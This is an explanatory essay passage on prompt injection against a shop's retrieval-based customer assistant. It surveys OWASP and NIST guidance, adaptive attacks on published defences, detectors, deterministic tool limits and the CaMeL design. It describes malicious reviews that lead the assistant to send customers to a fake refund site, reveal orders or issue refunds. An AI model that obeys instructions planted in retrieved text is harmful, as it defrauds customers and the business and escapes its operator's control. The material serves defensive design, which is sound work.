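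Even with a closed index, customers type their own messages, and the instruction helps a little here. If someone asks the assistant to write a poem or tries to talk it into a discount, a model that follows both clauses replies "I don't know", since the passages contain neither. This deters casual misuse, and it resembles the first measure on OWASP's list for preventing prompt injection, which is to constrain the model's behaviour, including through "strict context adherence" and limiting responses to specific tasks or topics.

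That recommendation is the best official support for treating the faithfulness instruction as a security measure. But OWASP presents the whole list as a way to mitigate the impact of injections, and states that it is unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent them exists. The same measure includes telling the model to ignore attempts to change its core instructions, which the shop's instruction does not do. OWASP also warns that retrieval does not fully mitigate the vulnerability. Other measures on the list limit the model's access and require human approval for risky actions, and these work even if the model stops following its instructions.

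A narrow task also protects the shop much better against customers than against reviewers. A customer's attempt to change the subject looks out of place when the instruction is to answer from the passages, but a reviewer's command is already in a passage and, if it concerns refunds, is also on topic.

OWASP's latest list, which it describes as drawing on thousands of real security incidents (OWASP, 2026), separates misinformation from prompt injection more clearly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative and current sources to address misinformation, which includes unsupported answers. For prompt injection, OWASP recommends designing the system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model may do and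 where its output may go. A faithfulness instruction fits the advice on misinformation but does very little to carry out the advice on prompt injection.

### Whether anything enforces the shop's priority

David C explains the lack of enforcement by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If a badly written website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the database may run part of that text as a command. The standard solution is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value whatever the visitor typed.

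A language model has no such separation. If a reviewer adds a malicious sentence m to the context C, the probability of an answer depends on the instruction I, that context and the question q together:

p(answer | I, C + m, q)

The instruction and the malicious sentence both enter this calculation as tokens. The model has learned to give some tokens more influence than others, but no separate component guarantees that I will win. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in these applications to the same cause, since models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the new OWASP entry also states that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. (Respan sells security tests for AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem.)

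One objection is that models do distinguish between sources. AI companies label each message by author, train models on examples in which messages conflict, and reward them for following the source with more authority. With enough varied examples, a model can learn to report a command in a web page instead of following it.

This training has helped. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser succeeded about 1% of the time with its newest safeguards, which it said was still a meaningful risk. A parameterised query, by comparison, doesn't let through one attack in a hundred. The objection is therefore right that a model is more likely to follow the shop than the reviewer, but it doesn't show that anything enforces the shop's priority.

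Researchers are still studying how the labels work inside a model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, quoted in Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), describes roles as human-controlled switches in an otherwise continuous system. It expects defence to remain "whack-a-mole" unless models achieve genuine role perception. It also raises the concern that innocuous-looking text could gradually shift a model's state even if nothing in it resembles a command.

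The labels can also be wrong. If the shop puts retrieved passages in the developer message, as in OpenAI's typical layout, the malicious review carries the developer's label. Even a model trained perfectly on roles would then have reason to give the review more weight than the customer's question. The shop can reduce this risk by putting retrieved text in a message with less authority and marking it as untrusted.

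David C thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. OpenAI similarly says that some prompt injection attacks on its browser agent are likely here to stay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*), though it is optimistic about reducing the risks over time (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*).

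### What changes when someone is trying to break it

An attacker whose review fails can rewrite it and post it again. By contrast, the gap left by the shop's missing rule about opened goods doesn't adapt to the instruction. If the shop improves the instruction's wording and fabrications fall, they will probably stay down as long as the model, the documents and the customers' questions remain similar.

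Suppose that each new version has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n versions works is:

1 - 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one version succeeds is about 63% with 100 versions and about 95% with 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a higher chance of success, while a defence that blocks a whole type of attack will stop every repetition of it.

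The two kinds of test also measure different quantities:

fabrication rate = average of P(fabrication | q) over customers' questions q

weakness to attack = maximum of P(harm | m) over the texts m that an attacker could write

In the Balzac test, the abstention clause lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's average rate of fabrication. A model can have a very low average failure rate and still fail often on the worst input, because that input may be one that no ordinary customer or reviewer would ever write.

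In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). The defences included Microsoft's marking method, specially trained models and detectors. For most of the 12, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

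These researchers had more skill and patience than most people who might attack a shop, so 90% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The rise from near zero matters more. If purpose-built defences can look almost perfect until someone studies them, the shop should expect even less protection from an instruction that nobody designed as a defence.

Defenders can adapt as well. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals find them. The Decoder reports that this search uncovered a new class of attacks and that OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. This weakens the premise a little, since attackers are no longer the only ones who can adapt, but it also confirms that the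 earlier version had a weakness its developers hadn't known about. NIST notes that an evaluation covers a particular moment and may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find.

David C expects that most attackers will have to refine an attack before it works, and advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools to spot failed attempts. The shop could look for repeated reviews from one account or replies that mention an unfamiliar website.

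Another objection is that prompt injection is fairly rare in records of actual harm. For its 2026 list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Respan reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. It ranked first because security practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident record.

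OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. Many assistants may instead have had nothing worth stealing and no power to do anything serious. In either case, a shop whose assistant only answers questions may reasonably spend more effort on fabrication than on injection. That may no longer be reasonable once the shop gives the assistant access to orders and payments.

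When the shop changes models, its fabrication rate and its resistance to malicious commands could improve together, because a model that follows developers' instructions better than its predecessor may be both more faithful to its documents and harder to hijack. But a model that gives great weight to its documents might also be easier to mislead through them. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from a document containing a false statement, all five repeated the statement every time. The shop can't tell from the fabrication rate which of these applies, so it has to put harmless test commands in a copy of its index and count how often the assistant follows them.

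### What detectors can and cannot do

A detector looks for malicious text before the model reads it, or for suspicious output afterwards. It may be a set of rules or another model that only classifies text. Unlike the instruction, it can block a passage without relying on the model to comply.

The simplest detectors look for phrases that attackers have used before. David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A detector that uses a language model can recognise more variations, but NIST notes that such detectors can also be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. A review that misleads the assistant into treating refunds as handled elsewhere could mislead the detector too.

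False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop has 10,000 reviews, 10 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of malicious reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

malicious reviews flagged = 10 × 0.9 = 9

ordinary reviews flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

In this invented example, staff have to read about 109 reviews to remove 9 of the 10 malicious ones, and the tenth stays in the index. The shop might well think this worthwhile, since 109 is far fewer than 10,000, but it can't treat the remaining reviews as safe.

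NVIDIA recommends restricting what people can submit. In its example about books, the developer could limit the length of each entry and convert entries into a fixed format. Similarly, the shop could give its assistant only the star ratings, which the software calculates, and leave out the text of the reviews. An average of 4.2 stars contains no instructions for the model to follow, but the assistant could no longer tell customers why people like the headphones.

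### Limits on what the assistant may do

If some attacks will get through, the shop needs to know what a successful one could do. David C advises developers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools, and to treat the worst result as the possible impact. The shop's present assistant can only write replies, but many companies would like theirs to do more, and each new capability increases the harm an attack could cause. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise says that as agents gain tools and sources of data, attackers have more to target than a single user's prompt would suggest.

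| What the assistant can do | What a successful attack could cause | A limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Write replies | A customer gives card details to a false refund website | Software removes links to any site except the shop's own |
| Look up orders | The assistant reveals another customer's address | The database returns only the orders of the customer who has logged in |
| Send emails | A stranger receives a customer's details | Software sends emails only to the address on the customer's account |
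| Issue refunds | The shop pays for goods that nobody has returned | Software checks the order, the date and the amount before paying |

None of the limits in the last column depends on the model's judgement. The software that checks a refund doesn't take reviews as input, so no review can change its result. David C recommends this kind of deterministic safeguard, which always gives the same result for the same input, over relying only on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. The limits have to be in ordinary code, because a sentence in the system prompt that forbids refunds above $20 is one more instruction that the model might not follow.

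Some arithmetic shows why limits become more important as the assistant gains powers. The expected loss from attacks is:

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 1% succeed, and each success costs the shop a $500 refund. The expected loss is $5,000. If better training or marking halves the success rate, the loss falls to $2,500. If the shop instead caps automatic refunds at $20, the loss falls to $200 with the success rate unchanged. If attackers adapt and the success rate rises to 50%, the loss is $10,000 with the cap and $250,000 without it. The shop would still want a daily limit on total refunds, because an attacker can collect many small ones.

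A related rule is that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. David C credits the rule to a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who posts a review has no right to issue refunds or read orders, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while that review is in its prompt. The shop could follow this rule by using one assistant for questions about products, with access to reviews but no tools, and another for orders, with tools but no access to reviews.

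Requiring human approval also limits what a malicious command can do. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, Google's guidance for phone app developers, advises showing the user a confirmation dialog before a model's suggestion leads to a message or a call. OWASP also recommends human approval for high-risk actions. But if the assistant writes the summary that staff approve, an attacker who controls the assistant may control the summary too, so the approval screen should take the order number, date and amount directly from the shop's database. People also approve requests without reading them if there are too many, so the shop should require approval only for unusual or expensive cases.

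### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to build the system so that untrusted text can't choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a design of this kind from Google and ETH Zurich. David C points to the paper as one of the first major publications on the approach.

CaMeL gives one model only the user's request and has it write a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, extracts information from the untrusted documents. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that would break the developer's rules. In AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out tasks such as handling email and bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for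 an undefended system.

The shop's plan for a refund might be to look up the order, compare the purchase date with today's date, check that staff have received the goods unopened, and pay the original card. A malicious review can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never receives it. If the second model extracts a false payment address from a document, the software has a record that the address came from an untrusted source and can refuse to use it.

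The loss of 7 percentage points is moderate, but it would be larger if the shop's tasks were hard to plan in advance. For example, if a customer asks the assistant to "do whatever the returns email says", the plan depends on the email, which the design is supposed to keep from influencing the plan.

The design also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still make the assistant summarise a document wrongly, since this needs no forbidden action. A reviewer could still get the second model to report that the shop gives full refunds on opened goods, and the customer with the opened headphones would then read this. Separating reviews from policy pages would prevent that particular mistake. The design mainly protects the shop's money and its customers' data.

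As a last resort, David C advises against using a language model at all if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The shop can still use one for refunds by having the assistant explain the policy and collect the order number, while a web form with fixed rules decides whether to pay.
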